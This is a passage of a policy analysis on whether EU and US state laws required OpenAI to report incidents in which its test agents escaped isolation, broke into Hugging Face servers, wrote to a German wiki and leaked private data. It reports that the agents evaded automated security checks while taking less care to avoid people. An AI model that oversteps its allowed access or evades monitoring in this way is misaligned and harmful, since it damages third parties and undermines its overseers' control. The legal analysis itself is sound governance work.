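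Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, it is impossible to judge how well the duty to report worked. The AI Office knew about the wiki before the public did if OpenAI filed in mid-August, but could have read about it in the news first if OpenAI filed on 6 September. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

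After the Hugging Face incident, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Fortune (2026), Ryan said the company refused to answer. Two legislators writing on their own can't compel a company to reply.

### When the EU's deadlines begin

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The fifteen-day limit comes from the code, although Fortune attributes it to Article 55. Reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The Commission published a template for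 them in November 2025.

The developer decides whether an incident meets the legal criteria for reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company analyses each incident to make that decision. It also lists the press and regulators among the sources from which OpenAI may first learn of an incident.

Both deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. In the Hugging Face case, the five-day period could have started on any of several dates. The last column is based on the assumption that OpenAI told the Commission on 21 July, the later of the two possible days.

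| When OpenAI became aware | Five-day deadline | Notice on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Early June | About seven weeks late |
| 27 June | 2 July | 19 days late |
| 5 July | 10 July | 11 days late |
| 20 July | 25 July | Four days early |

The last row fits the Hugging Face breach most naturally, because OpenAI didn't know before 20 July that its models had caused it. The earlier rows concern OpenAI's own systems, which the models also compromised. An odd log entry in May probably wasn't a serious breach. The case for 5 July is stronger, because OpenAI opened a security incident that day and removed exposed credentials. But its leaders still didn't understand the wider problem, and it is unclear whether a company is "aware" of something that only some of its staff have noticed.

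A report on 10 July would have reached the AI Office one day before the models got into Hugging Face's servers. The Office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop testing. The reporting duty had applied for a year, as Tech Policy Press notes, but the Office could not enforce it until 2 August. It could still have asked what OpenAI had changed before restarting the tests.

Neither deadline clearly applied to the wiki incident. The agents stole nothing there, and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but neither the company nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

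### Whether the EU's duty covers unreleased models

OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model never meant for release. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the Centre for European Policy, concludes that the case probably falls outside the EU's reporting duty. It relies on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market.

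In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about this incident but warn that EU law may not require companies to report future ones. They also say OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

Article 2(8) seems to cover an internal test of an unreleased model. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its models isolated, so their escape probably didn't turn the test into a real-world trial.

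However, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI reports that agents running on it copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public data set. OpenAI's first announcement contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", so GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently on sale by then. If so, Article 2(8) no longer excluded tests of it.

Article 55 also gives Küsters less support than he suggests. It places the duty on the provider, and OpenAI is already a provider because it sells other models of this kind. The clause on incidents does not require the model involved to be on sale, and another clause requires providers to assess risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Küsters's analysis leaves out the best textual argument for his position, which is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before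 their release.

Bastians and Herbosch are probably right about the Hugging Face incident, because a released model took part, but Küsters would probably be right about an otherwise identical incident that involved only the research model. The duty to report should not depend on this difference. If OpenAI had left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the test, Hugging Face would have suffered most of the same damage, but OpenAI might have had no duty to tell anyone in Brussels. Küsters also considers this gap a problem and wants the Commission to close it through guidance, the code or a separate procedure. He points out that aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

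### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define using the same four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in may not meet this definition.

| Category of incident | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
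| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

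A catastrophic risk is one of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as in California's rules on internal use. The definition of an incident depends on how much harm occurred, not on whether the model is on sale, so the EU argument over unreleased models hardly matters in these states. A developer that loses control of a model, as OpenAI did, doesn't have to report it under the third category if nobody is injured.

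The fourth category covers any incident, with or without injury, that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and in which the model used deceptive techniques against its developer outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in an independent assessment that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but had put less effort into avoiding people. This makes deception easier to establish. The second condition is probably met too, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to make models deceive OpenAI.

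The third condition is the hardest to meet. The break-in hurt no one and did limited financial damage, and better hacking skills don't by themselves show that a disaster is closer. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the incident revealed little about future danger. A court could still decide that a warning doesn't meet the law's standard.

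Requiring all three conditions gives a developer plenty of room to stay silent. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks that each one is 70% likely to be met, and that they are independent:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

She could honestly advise that the incident probably isn't reportable, although she thinks every condition is more likely than not to be met.

Arnold and Llerena's argument therefore holds up well, at least for the period when OpenAI would have had to decide. The strongest evidence of deception appeared 36 days after OpenAI's public announcement and came from the kind of investigation that an incident report is supposed to prompt. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. At present, even a mandatory report may contain little more than a date and a short summary.

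It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report in any of the three states. State officials have used other means to get information. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. The break-in was public by then, so these officials knew which company to ask and what to ask about.

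### Researchers and whistleblowers

Outsiders could discover both incidents because the models left traces outside OpenAI. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, and anyone could read the posts on the wiki. If the agents had exchanged the same messages only on OpenAI's internal network, the four researchers could not have found them.

In a case like that, a regulator would depend on the company or its employees to report it. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents writing to a wiki might not qualify. The law also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI's policy allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation,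 but a concern raised inside the company reaches a regulator only if someone passes it on.

Employees can also use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool, but no figures on its use appear to be public. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of whistleblower reports every year from 2027, so California has no published figures yet either. There is no public sign that a whistleblower alerted a regulator to either incident.

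Legal uncertainty probably discourages such reports. The OpenAI team that saw models reaching the internet in May could have contacted the AI Office. But they would have had to conclude that a fault in an internal test might violate the AI Act, and specialist lawyers still disagree about that.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents and promised a framework within weeks. It also said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide. Eleven days later, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such incidents, along with six reports on behaviour seen in the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing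 a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

The framework deals with incidents that the EU's code handles badly, in which a model does something unintended but causes no measurable harm. There is a reasonable argument against making companies report all such incidents to regulators. Models often behave oddly in tests, mostly in ways that interest only researchers, and a regulator that received every report might miss the few that matter.

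OpenAI's six reports suggest that a company can select a manageable number. If 15 developers each reported at the same rate, the AI Office would receive 180 reports a year:

15 × 6 × 2 = 180

That is about one every two days. The true number of serious cases may be higher, because OpenAI chose what to include and the framework is voluntary. Nobody outside the company can calculate what share of its incidents the six represent.

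### The EU inquiry

The AI Office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

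The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. A company that reports an incident early and honestly may therefore give the Commission evidence against itself, but it risks a separate penalty if it leaves out the worst part, as Cruise did in its crash reports.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would avoid the question of whether the companies had to report them. The clause of Article 55 on risks from development gives this approach some support, but the companies could still invoke the research exemption in Article 2(8). Constantin reported that lawyers interviewed in October doubted that the Act covers testing at all. If the Commission opens formal cases, it will have to take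 a position on the exemption, and a company that disagrees can challenge a decision against it in the EU's courts.
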